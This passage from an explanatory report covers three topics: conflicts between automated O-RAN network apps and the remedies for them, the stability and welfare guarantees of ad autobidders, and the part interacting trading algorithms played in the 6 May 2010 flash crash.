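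PACIFISTA averages these distances over the performance measures that matter to the operator. For the heavy-data slice, the baseline app scored 0.21 with the similar app and 0.59 with the very different one. An operator who tolerates conflicts up to 0.25 would accept the first pair, with its 16.4% loss, and reject the second. Raising the limit to 0.5 would let two more of the scripted apps run alongside the baseline app.

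This score might understate a conflict because it compares what each app achieves alone. The two apps trained by Cinemre and colleagues both pursued a high data rate, so their performance profiles might look similar and produce a low severity score, even though the apps lost up to 16% when run together. A profile also depends on the quality of the sandbox. Hoffmann and colleagues, who develop such apps, reported in 2023 that the field lacked trusted simulators and agreed testing methods.

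Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, used profiles of each app running alone to predict how two apps would perform together. Because the latest command determines the setting, they gave more weight to the app that acts more often. If an energy-saving app acts every 2 seconds and a throughput app every 10, the weights are 5/6 and 1/6. On Colosseum, with three users and two rule-based apps, the predictions for throughput and queue length were close to the measurements. The prediction for resource blocks was less accurate when the energy-saving app acted more often, partly because that app always leaves users enough blocks to meet their requests. The method assumes that each app behaves much the same with or without the other. The researchers caution that it may be less accurate when apps strongly affect each other, as trained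 apps that respond to network conditions might.

### What each remedy must know

Profiling helps an operator decide which apps to leave out. Other remedies aim to use several apps, and they differ mainly in the information they require.

Joint or "team" training requires the most cooperation between vendors, because the apps share their intended actions while they train. Even if vendors agreed to this, their apps might never run together. Cinemre and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which apps an operator will run at the same time.

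A priority rule needs no access to the apps' internal workings. The operator ranks the apps and identifies the settings that affect each other, and when two commands conflict, the controller rejects the one from the lower-ranked app. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, a 2026 paper, favours remedies like this that operate outside the apps, because vendors share little information and update their products independently.

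*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a priority rule with real phones and radio signals. The test used two hand-written apps, one that favoured a priority slice and one that divided the blocks equally between two slices. With one phone in each slice, both apps' formulas gave each slice 50%, and the network was stable. When another phone joined the priority slice, the first app's formula gave that slice 58%, while the second's still gave it 50%. In one run, this disagreement made a phone's throughput swing between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. The priority rule stopped the swings by rejecting the second app's commands. Removing the second app would have had the same effect in this test.

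Which app gets priority also matters. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated one app that balanced traffic between cells and another that tried to prevent unnecessary switches between them. Without a priority rule, users' average satisfaction with their data rate was 63.3%. It rose to 65.5% when the app that limited switching had priority and fell to 63.0% when the traffic-balancing app did. Each figure comes from only 200 simulated seconds, so the small drop may not be meaningful.

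A scheduler instead decides which apps may act and when. Cinemre and colleagues trained one that used users' average speed and the amount of traffic to choose whether to run their power app, their block app or both. It did better than the uncoordinated pair but worse than a single app. When the scheduler turned an app off, that app's last settings stayed in force and probably became outdated as users moved. The scheduler did best after the researchers added two simple apps, one that divides power equally and one that divides blocks equally. It could then pair a trained app with the equal division used in that app's training.

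Distillation replaces several apps with one. Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *xApp Distillation*, simulated an operator that buys two trained apps, records how they act in many situations and trains a new app to imitate both. One original app controlled resource blocks, the other controlled transmit power, and both moved phones between cells. The new app did all three jobs. The operator does not need the apps' code or training data, but the training formula uses the score each app assigns to every available action, which a vendor's product might not reveal. Cinemre and colleagues note that the operator may also have to repeat the process when network conditions change.

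Causal analysis helps an operator judge which conflicts matter by estimating how much each setting affects performance. Sharma and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes with randomly chosen bandwidth, power, resource blocks and numbers of antennas. On average, more power slightly raised spectral efficiency (the amount of data carried per unit of spectrum), and more bandwidth slightly lowered it. No apps ran in the simulation. In a live network, apps choose settings in response to conditions, so it would be harder to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of those conditions.

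| Remedy | What it must know | Measured benefit | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team training | The other apps' intended actions during training | Higher data rates than separately trained apps, with no figure given | Simulation by Erdol and colleagues |
| Priority rule | Which settings affect each other, and which app matters more | Standard deviation of throughput fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second | Over-the-air test with three phones by Sultana and colleagues |
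| Scheduler | Traffic, users' speed and the operator's goal | Highest total data rate of all the options tested, but only with the two simple apps added | Simulation with 16 users by Cinemre and colleagues |
| Distillation | Each app's scores for its possible actions | 83% less network outage than team training at 10 megabits per second, and 33% less than separate training at 50 | Simulation of a 250-metre square by Erdol and colleagues |
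| Causal analysis | Settings and performance across many conditions | None, because the study did not test a fix | Simulation with one base station and one user by Sharma and colleagues |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the remedies, because the studies used different apps and measures. In the distillation study, the jointly and separately trained apps also ran under a remedy proposed by the O-RAN Alliance. That remedy ignores one app in a direct conflict and reverses an action if performance then deteriorates. Some of distillation's advantage may come from having no actions ignored or reversed in this way.

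### From testbeds to commercial networks

None of these experiments measured conflicts in a commercial network. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) compare their work in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* with six earlier studies: one worked example, three simulations and two testbeds with no more than three phones.

One test used five phones and hand-written apps. In 17 minutes, a detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 implicit ones. Most were unavoidable because of the test's design. Three copies of an app each reserved 40% of the cell for one phone, which adds up to 120%, while the slice containing each phone could never receive more than 39%. After logging a conflict, the detector ignored repeats of it for 20 seconds, so the direct and indirect totals mainly reflect the length of the run, not how often conflicts would occur in normal use.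 Contradictory commands also did not always have the intended effect, since slices often used more than their supposed maximum.

Commercial use is growing, but the public information is mostly about adoption. *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (RCR Wireless News, 2026) includes a market research firm's forecast that spending on these controllers and their apps will grow by 40% a year through 2030. In a panel discussion hosted by Pearce (*Ericsson panel highlights on collaboration and rApps ecosystems*, 2026), Gustavo Hylander of Ericsson, which sells a platform for such apps, called ecosystems of many companies essential to network automation.

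The commercial deployments that AT&T and Verizon announced involve rApps, which act more slowly than the xApps used in the experiments described here. Slower apps give engineers more time to notice a problem, but they can still conflict. The apps that Sultana and colleagues tested acted only once every ten seconds and still made throughput swing.

It is also unclear how many vendors' apps will share a network. According to *Tuesday (telco diary)* (Blackman, 2026), Open RAN's focus is moving from a wider choice of suppliers towards standard interfaces, as operators weigh the cost and complexity of integration. If an operator buys most of its apps from one supplier, that supplier can train or test them together, and independently trained apps may clash less often than the research assumes.

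## Do automated ad bidders settle down?

Automated ad bidders settle down in some markets and not in others. In a standard model, two competing bidders always settle down, but researchers have constructed markets with three or more bidders in which bids cycle forever or become chaotic. How often live auctions behave this way is much less clear. Like a mobile operator, an advertising platform runs the shared system and often many of the controllers that use it.

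### From a target to a bid

Advertisers competing for a slot on a web page often bid an amount per click. The platform multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance of a click, so a bid of $2 with a 5% chance counts as 10 cents. Under the second-price rule, the highest bidder wins the slot and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser that wants to maximise value minus cost should bid what the slot is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

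Most advertisers now give general instructions to an autobidder, a program that chooses individual bids for them. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes such programs as near-universal on mature platforms. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an instruction to get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day, at most $2 per click on average and at most $10 on any one click.

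The limit on average cost, called a return-on-spend target, changes the best way to bid. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an advertiser bids what each slot is worth at its target and wins two slots, worth 8 in total, for 7. If it raises all its bids by a sixth, it also wins a slot worth 7 at a price of 8. It overpays for that slot but still meets its target, because it now spends 15 in total on slots worth 15, up from 8.

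The autobidder in this example multiplies the worth of every slot by the same number, 7/6, called its multiplier. Using one multiplier for all slots is the best strategy in second-price auctions when each slot is a tiny part of the total, and it means the autobidder has only one number to adjust.

### How the multiplier moves

An autobidder's surplus is the total worth of the slots it wins minus the total price it pays. The target requires this surplus to be zero or more. If there is a surplus, the autobidder can afford to bid higher and win more slots. If there is a deficit, it has to bid lower. A simple rule is

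new multiplier = old multiplier + η × surplus,

where η is the learning rate. Paes Leme and colleagues studied the continuous version, in which the multiplier m changes at a rate equal to the surplus U:

dm/dt = U.

Suppose a shoe shop and a bike shop compete for two slots. Slot A is worth $2 to the shoe shop and $1 to the bike shop, and slot B is worth $1 to the shoe shop and $2 to the bike shop. As long as each shop wins its preferred slot, it pays the other shop's multiplier times $1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and starting multipliers of 1.2 and 1, the first updates are as follows.

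| Updates so far | Shoe shop's multiplier | Bike shop's multiplier | Shoe shop's surplus | Bike shop's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.40 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.55 | $0.45 | $0.00 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 1.55 | $0.45 | −$0.23 |

The gap between the multipliers grows by half with every update, from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.675. The shop with the higher multiplier makes the other pay more, so the other has to bid lower, which reduces the price of the first shop's slot. Eventually the shoe shop outbids the bike shop for slot B too. The market settles into a stable state with the bike shop's multiplier at about 1. The shoe shop pays $3 for two slots that are worth $3 to it. Both autobidders meet their targets, even though the bike shop wins nothing.

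An autobidder handles a budget similarly, but it compares its spending with a target rate. In the rule that Gaitonde and colleagues analysed, the bid is the slot's worth divided by 1 + μ, where μ rises after an auction that cost more than the target rate and falls after one that cost less. Suppose an advertiser has $100 for 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents per auction, and every slot is worth 60 cents to it. With μ at 1, it bids 30 cents. If it wins and pays 25 cents, it is 15 cents over its target, so a learning rate of 0.2 raises μ to 1.03 and lowers the next bid to 29.6 cents. If it then loses, μ falls to 1.01 and the bid rises to 29.9 cents. Lucier and colleagues handle a budget and a return-on-spend target together by calculating a bid for each and using the lower one.

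These autobidders keep learning after deployment, although they learn only one or two numbers here. They can also meet their targets without settling. Under the continuous rule, the total surplus over any period equals the change in the multiplier. So if the multiplier stays within fixed limits, the average surplus approaches zero over time, however much the bids swing.

### Bidding wars in early search auctions

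Bids in search auctions were already failing to settle long before today's autobidders. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) examined auctions run by Google and by Overture, an early seller of search advertising that Yahoo later bought. They found evidence of strategic bidding and estimated that Overture's revenue between June 2002 and June 2003 might have been higher without it. In a 2006 draft, they also concluded that strategic bidding had not disappeared over time.

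Bids can cycle when winners pay their own bids. Suppose the top slot on a search page brings 100 clicks and the next slot brings 50. The minimum bid is 10 cents, and two advertisers value a click at 60 and 80 cents. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until the top slot costs more than 35 cents per click. At that point, the advertiser with the 60-cent value earns more by dropping its bid to 10 cents and taking the lower slot. The other advertiser can then keep the top slot for 11 cents, so it lowers its bid too, and they start outbidding each other again.

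Cycles also appear in search-engine data from second-price auctions, so the payment rule isn't the only cause. But these older cycles are weak evidence about modern autobidders. An advertiser in a bidding war seeks profit and reacts to a particular rival's bid, whereas an autobidder with a return-on-spend target reacts to its total surplus across many slots.

### Pairs, rings and logic gates

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two autobidders under the continuous rule always converge if their multipliers stay bounded and each slot is a tiny part of the total. The bidders may have several resting points. In the market with the two shops, both multipliers could rest at 2, with each shop winning its preferred slot, but even the slightest difference between them moves the market towards an outcome in which one shop wins both slots.

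Three autobidders may not converge. In one example, they form a ring in which each one's bids set the price that the next pays for its preferred slot. If the first raises its bids, the second pays more and has to lower its bids. The third then pays less and can raise its bids, which makes the first pay more and lower its bids. The three bid multipliers cycle this way indefinitely.

Each link in the ring reverses the direction of a change, so the outcome depends on whether the number of autobidders is odd or even. With an odd number, the change comes back reversed and the bids cycle, while with an even number it comes back reinforced and the market settles into one of two stable states, with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring. Simulations of rings with four and five autobidders behaved this way. Models of genes that suppress one another in a ring show the same pattern, but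 the match is only approximate because a rival's higher bid can occasionally help an autobidder by winning an overpriced slot that the autobidder would otherwise have bought.

Linking several rings produced more complicated motion. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated nine autobidders in three rings of three. The first ring pushed down the second ring's bids, and the second and third pushed down each other's. The multipliers became quasi-periodic, meaning they combined cycles that never line up exactly, so the overall pattern never repeats. This motion is still fairly predictable, because two markets that start close together stay close for a long time.

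In addition to the simulations, Paes Leme and colleagues proved that autobidders can reproduce any motion of a linear system over a finite period, including regular cycles and quasi-periodic motion. In one market they constructed, two multipliers trace a circle.

Autobidders can act as logic gates. Paes Leme and colleagues imitate a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0, by letting an autobidder's high multiplier stand for 1 and its low multiplier stand for 0. The output autobidder always wins one slot for less than it is worth and can use the savings to buy a second, overpriced slot. When all the input multipliers are low, the savings cover the second slot, and the output multiplier rises to its high value. Any high input raises the price of the first slot, which leaves too little savings for the second, so the output multiplier stays low.

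A network of three such gates required 21 autobidders. In a simulation, the three autobidders that represented the gates settled on one high multiplier and two low ones, which solves the network's equations. Three NOT gates in a ring have no solution, because each gate's output would have to be the opposite of the one before it, and the corresponding market cycled regularly.

More generally, every network of this kind has a corresponding market with exactly one stable state for each consistent solution. Finding a consistent solution is NP-hard, so no known fast method can find a stable state in every such market. This is a worst-case result, and a typical market may be easy to analyse. When the network has no feedback loops, the corresponding market converges from almost every starting point.

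Gaitonde and colleagues note that even finding an equilibrium for bidders with limited budgets in second-price auctions belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Research on this question is still active. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) cites two papers from October 2026 on auctions with several slots.

### Two routes to chaos

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that autobidders can behave chaotically as well as quasi-periodically. One of their constructions uses an elaborate market and works even when multipliers adjust continuously. Others need only one or two autobidders but depend on a large learning rate.

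The elaborate market imitates Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit. Three quantities describe the circuit's state, and each becomes the multiplier of one autobidder. In the circuit, an increase in one quantity can increase another. Competition between autobidders mostly has the opposite effect, because when one bids more, the others face higher prices and have to lower their multipliers. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore gave autobidders companions whose multipliers stay close to 3 minus the original. When the original multiplier rises, the companion's falls, so an autobidder that competes with the companion pays less and can bid more.

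The circuit also contains a component that responds nonlinearly to voltage. To reproduce its response, the market needs many slots with reserve (minimum) prices at carefully chosen levels. The market has to be this elaborate because an ordinary auction has neither the companions nor the right set of reserve prices.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that such a market can follow the circuit's equations as closely as desired. This doesn't prove that the market is chaotic, because a small error in the equations can change the long-term behaviour. Their evidence for chaos is numerical. Small differences between two runs grew at about 0.14 per unit of model time, doubling roughly every five units. They also checked a geometric condition used in the proof of chaos for the original circuit, which the market appeared to satisfy, but they did not carry out the rigorous computer verification. The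 circuit stays chaotic when its component values are slightly off, which suggests that the market doesn't need perfectly tuned values either.

The simpler route to chaos uses the same market as the shoe shop and the bike shop, but with updates in separate steps and a multiplicative rule. If both shops start with the same multiplier m, the next one is

m × e^(η(2 − m)).

This is the Ricker map, which biologists developed to describe fish populations. The surplus is zero at m = 2. Near that point, each update multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 2η, so the multipliers settle only if η is below 1. This is the same kind of overreaction as in the rule for unused link capacity, where the corresponding factor was 1 − Nk.

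| Learning rate η | Successive multipliers, starting at 1 | Long-term behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.46, 1.63, 2.28, 1.78 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | Alternates |
| 1.5 | 4.48, 0.11, 1.85, 2.32 | Irregular |

For these slot values, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the map is chaotic when the learning rate η is at least 1.61. Chaos requires a large learning rate because small steps approximate the continuous rule, under which two autobidders always converge.

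The result is fragile in other ways. The formula holds only while both multipliers are exactly equal, and the example with the two shops shows how quickly a small difference can grow. An autobidder also has no good reason to use a multiplier below 1, because it would miss slots that cost less than they are worth. When Anagnostides and colleagues set a minimum of 1, the chaos disappeared and the multipliers alternated between two values. With η at 1.5, those values would still be far apart, at 1 and 4.48.

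Chaos can also occur with a single autobidder. Suppose it bids on many equally valuable slots whose reserve prices are spread evenly from zero upwards. Under the additive update rule, its multiplier then follows the logistic map, one of the best-studied examples of chaos. At a learning rate of 3, a multiplier that starts at 1 goes to 2.5, 0.63, 1.91 and 2.16. A developer could therefore discover this problem by testing the autobidder alone.

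In the market with two autobidders, average revenue and the average value of the slots to their winners were the same with chaos as without it, but in the market with one autobidder, both averages were far lower when the multiplier was chaotic.

How often the software updates matters as much as the learning rate. If an autobidder with a rate of 0.01 adds up its surplus over 1,000 auctions before each update, the update is as large as it would be with a rate of 10 applied to the average surplus. A rate that seems low for updates after every auction could therefore cause overshooting if the software updates once an hour.

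### The effect of the payment rule

Platforms can influence stability through the payment rule. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so an autobidder with multiplier m pays m times the worth of every slot it wins. Its surplus is therefore (1 − m) times the total worth of its slots. Other autobidders affect how many slots it wins, but not whether it has a surplus or a deficit. Whenever it wins any slots, its multiplier moves towards 1. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that under this rule the whole market converges to multipliers of 1, whatever its structure.

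Further simulations, in a market of linked rings, mixed the two rules by charging the winner a weighted average of its own bid and the second-highest bid. The market settled once the weight on the second-highest bid fell below about 85%, so a small first-price component was enough to stop the swings in this example.

However, scaling all bids by one multiplier may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction. An advertiser could profit from software that bids differently, and the convergence proof might not apply to that software. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) gives an example in which the advice bidders receive makes their bids oscillate.

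Suppose one long advert competes with two short ones for the same break. The long advert's bidder offers 10, and the short adverts' bidders offer 8 each and win with a total of 16. Either of them could have bid 2 and still won, as long as the other stayed at 8. If the platform tells both of them this and both cut their bids to 2, their total falls to 4 and they lose. They then raise their bids again, and the cycle can repeat. The paper found that bidding converged under another form of feedback, which coordinates the discounts so that the two short adverts still win together.

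### A guarantee that doesn't need convergence

A market that never settles may still give most slots to advertisers that value them. The usual measure for this is liquid welfare, the most that advertisers would be willing and able to pay for what they received. Each advertiser contributes either its budget or the total value of the slots it won, whichever is smaller. If an advertiser with a $100 budget wins slots worth $150, it contributes $100. If another with the same budget wins slots worth $40, it contributes $40, and liquid welfare is $140. Liquid welfare doesn't depend on the prices they actually paid.

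Gaitonde and colleagues proved that when all advertisers use the budget rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the maximum, minus an error that becomes negligible per auction as the number of auctions grows. Lucier and colleagues extended the result to advertisers that also have return-on-spend targets. Both results hold for first-price and second-price auctions, even if the bids never converge.

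Under the budget rule, when an autobidder holds its bids down to save money, it spends close to its target rate. It never pays more than a slot is worth, so it gets at least as much value as it spends. When it isn't holding its bids down, it bids each slot's full value. If it then loses a slot it would have won in the best possible allocation, the winner must have paid at least what the slot was worth to the loser. The value lost this way therefore can't exceed the platform's revenue. Since revenue can't exceed liquid welfare, the best possible liquid welfare is at most about twice the actual level.

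Convergence would not improve the guarantee. In the final state of the two-shop market, the slots are worth a total of $3 to their winner, which is 75% of the maximum of $4, reached when each shop wins its preferred slot. If the preferred slots were worth $100 each and the others still $1, the same kind of final state would achieve only $101 out of $200. This is close to the worst case, because Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that liquid welfare at an equilibrium can't fall below half of the maximum.

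A single advertiser can also do badly even when the guarantee holds. The bike shop wins nothing, although total liquid welfare is well above half the best level. The algorithm of Lucier and colleagues gives an advertiser some protection because it never breaks the budget or the return-on-spend target, but the advertiser may still get very little.

Both papers also study regret, here the value an advertiser loses compared with a good bidding strategy. If the competition stays statistically the same, Gaitonde and colleagues' bound on regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of auctions. Ignoring constants, that is 10% per auction after 10,000 auctions and about 3% after a million. But if all the advertisers are learning at the same rate, the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer rules out a constant loss in every auction. It is still not known whether regret per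 auction can shrink toward zero for all advertisers at once.

Low regret for every advertiser would not guarantee high liquid welfare either. General results link low regret to good overall outcomes in auctions without budgets. Gaitonde and colleagues give an example with budgets in which every advertiser has low regret, but liquid welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible level. Their guarantee depends on how the autobidders update their bids, not just on how well each one does.

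### What the simulations found

In simulations by Lucier and colleagues, 16 autobidders running the same software competed in 9,000 auctions, under 12 combinations of payment rules, budgets and slot values. The multipliers did not always settle in that time, but the autobidders still kept to their budgets and targets, and regret per auction fell as the runs went on. All the algorithms tested reached similar liquid welfare, including two simple ones that far exceeded their spending limits, so liquid welfare alone would not have revealed the overspending.

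The most realistic test uses data from Microsoft's Bing. Gaitonde and colleagues took about 2.4 million auctions from one week in April 2022 and replaced the bids of all but the smallest campaigns with those of simulated autobidders. A December 2025 version of the paper compares four update rules. In second-price auctions, the best and worst rules differed by only about 1% in liquid welfare, but they differed more in regret. With ten times as many auctions, regret per auction would fall by a factor of about 2.7 under the paper's main rule and 2.1 under the worst.

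These results suggest that individual advertisers do better than the theory guarantees, at least when they all use the same software. The results don't show whether Bing's own autobidders settle, because the bids were simulated, every campaign in a run used the same update rule, and the reported results cover regret and liquid welfare, not the stability of the multipliers.

### When the platform runs the bidders

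Unlike rival congestion controllers, many autobidders are not trained independently. Lucier and colleagues justify assuming that all advertisers run the same algorithm by noting that the platform usually chooses and operates it. They expect few advertisers to build their own, because the platform's version takes no effort to set up and may have better data.

Unlike any sender on the internet, a platform in this position can choose learning rates for the whole market, test thousands of copies together, and change the payment rule if bids swing too much. It has a clear reason to act if a swing lowers its revenue, but it may not if the outcome is stable and leaves a few small advertisers with almost no ad space. Lucier and colleagues leave the effect on platform revenue as an open problem.

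Some advertisers use outside firms, so different kinds of bidding software still compete in the same auctions. Gaitonde and colleagues proved nearly the same welfare guarantee for markets where advertisers use different learning rates and choose among several related update rules. The guarantee does not cover arbitrary outside software, such as a bidder that tries to exhaust a rival's budget or one that learns to keep prices low.

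Public data on live autobidders are scarce. Gaitonde and colleagues had access to Bing's records through Microsoft but rescaled the published figures to avoid revealing commercial data. Edelman and Ostrovsky's records are more than twenty years old. Paes Leme and colleagues used constructed markets, as did Anagnostides and colleagues, and in these markets the same slots return in every period and only the bids change. In a live market, the audience, adverts and budgets change all the time. Even a researcher with a full record of bids would therefore have to separate the swings that autobidders cause in one another from ordinary responses to changing demand.

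## What part did interacting algorithms play in market flash crashes?

A flash crash is a sharp fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes. The best-documented one, on 6 May 2010, probably began with one very large sale when traders were already nervous, and interacting algorithms made prices fall faster and further. Researchers know more about flash crashes than about live ad auctions because regulators could obtain trading records for individual accounts. As far as outsiders can tell, most of the algorithms involved followed fixed rules.

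### Order books and the firms that fill them

An exchange sorts the orders in its order book by price. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the book until someone takes the other side. A market order trades at once at the best prices available. The book's depth is the total quantity waiting in it. A market is liquid when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much.

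Suppose a fund uses a market order to sell 500 contracts when the highest bid is 1,000.00. If buyers want at least 500 contracts at that price, the whole order sells at 1,000.00. If they want only 50 at each price, with prices a quarter of a point apart, the order goes through ten prices and the last contracts sell at 997.75. A thin order book, with few contracts wanted at each price, acts like a larger k in the rule for unused link capacity because it makes the same action have a bigger effect.

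Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. They can lose money on whatever they hold between trades, so they keep their holdings small. High-frequency traders use very fast software to trade much more often, and they usually keep their holdings small too. Aldridge writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) that high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s.

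The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini trade over four days to sort more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders, which accounted for 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash. Nearly 190 slower market makers accounted for another 10%. None of these traders had a duty to keep offering to trade.

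### 6 May 2010, step by step

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its automated program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination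 of manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

Under the volume rule, other people's trading could speed up the sale. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 4,500. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume doubles, the target doubles to 9,000, even though no new long-term buyer has arrived.

High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts and built a combined holding of about 3,300. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 to reduce their risk, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The program sold faster as volume rose, and the E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

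In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. Buy orders in the book shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of orders would move the price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until an auction set a new starting price. Prices then steadied and began to rise. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

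A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves, so that staff could check for faulty data and excessive losses. Because prices fell across the market, many systems paused at once. Some firms then returned with smaller or less attractive offers, and a significant number withdrew completely.

This left some market orders with nothing to trade against except stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes, priced far from the market, that market makers post to meet their formal duty to quote. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% away from earlier prices, some at one cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

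The pauses are an example of correlated response in a deployed system. Each firm's precaution was sensible, and one firm withdrawing alone would have had little effect.

### Who or what caused the crash?

The best evidence that the sell program contributed to the crash is the shortage of buyers who would hold their contracts. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that accounts making large net sales that day sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought during the 13-minute fall. Accounts making large net purchases bought only about 49,700 more than they sold. High-frequency traders and market makers could not fill the gap of about 34,000, since their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. By the end of the fall, the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or some 42% of the large sellers' net sales.

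News outlets widely identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the regulators did not name it. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said that its trades made up only 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. The 1% figure is a weak defence because much of the day's volume was the same contracts moving back and forth. According to Euromoney's *Circular trading*, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler made this point, saying that the order needed buyers willing to hold contracts for more than a few seconds.

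The timing of the program's sales is a better defence of it. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, and it sold them by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. It sold more contracts in those six minutes than in the 13 minutes when prices were falling. Its sales may have started the crash, but their effect depended on whether other traders were ready to buy.

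Withdrawal of liquidity helps explain that difference. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was no single culprit and that liquidity was already falling by mid-afternoon. The E-mini's buying depth had fallen by 55% before the large sale began, so the sale can't have caused that part of the decline. Later, firms withdrew partly because prices were falling, and their withdrawal made prices fall further. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a theory that such crashes can happen without bad news. In that theory, staying ready to trade all day is expensive, so market makers keep too little capacity for a rare surge of selling, and prices must fall a long way to attract other buyers.

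High-frequency traders could have added to the fall without changing their behaviour. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how the holdings of high-frequency traders and slower market makers moved with prices over the three days before the crash. When prices plunged, this relationship changed for the market makers but hardly at all for the high-frequency traders. A monitoring system that looked for unusual behaviour in each fast trader might therefore have missed their part in the crash.

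The 2014 draft concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it, and gave an example of how. Suppose buyers are bidding for only 100 more contracts at 1,000.00. High-frequency traders sell them those contracts, then immediately bid for 100 contracts at 999.75. If others keep selling, the high-frequency traders buy at the lower price and make $1,250 between them. In a calm market, this only speeds up a price move that was about to happen, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner and makes it riskier for slower market makers to stay.

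The trading records fit this explanation. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that immediately filled a waiting buy order. Their share rose to 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped, then fell to 15% just afterwards. But the draft has no estimate of the cost to market makers, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data. The published paper does not repeat the conclusion that high-frequency traders contributed, and it makes no causal claim about holdings and prices, which influence each other. It is therefore plausible that fast traders amplified the fall, but nobody has measured by how much.

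Spoofing may also have contributed to the crash. Spoofers mislead other traders by placing orders they intend to cancel. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of spoofing the E-mini on many days, including 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. According to the CFTC, his software had kept large sell orders in the book for more than two hours before the crash, at times worth nearly $200 million and making up over a fifth of all sell orders.

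Those orders may have pushed prices down and discouraged buyers. But Sarao had used similar tactics on other days without causing a crash, and had cancelled the orders shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used contain only completed trades, so they can't show how much the cancelled orders mattered.

These explanations are compatible. The sale created an unusually large shortage of buyers, the order book was already thin, and fast trading and simultaneous withdrawals probably made it thinner. Spoofing may have weakened the market beforehand, but the evidence for its effect on the crash is less direct.

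### Can ordinary strategies reproduce a crash?

Simulations show that ordinary trading strategies can be enough to produce a flash crash. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. The slow traders could switch between trading on an asset's estimated value and following price trends. The fast traders used the slow traders' orders to decide whether to buy or sell. These interactions produced flash crashes, which were more frequent when the fast traders cancelled orders at a higher rate.

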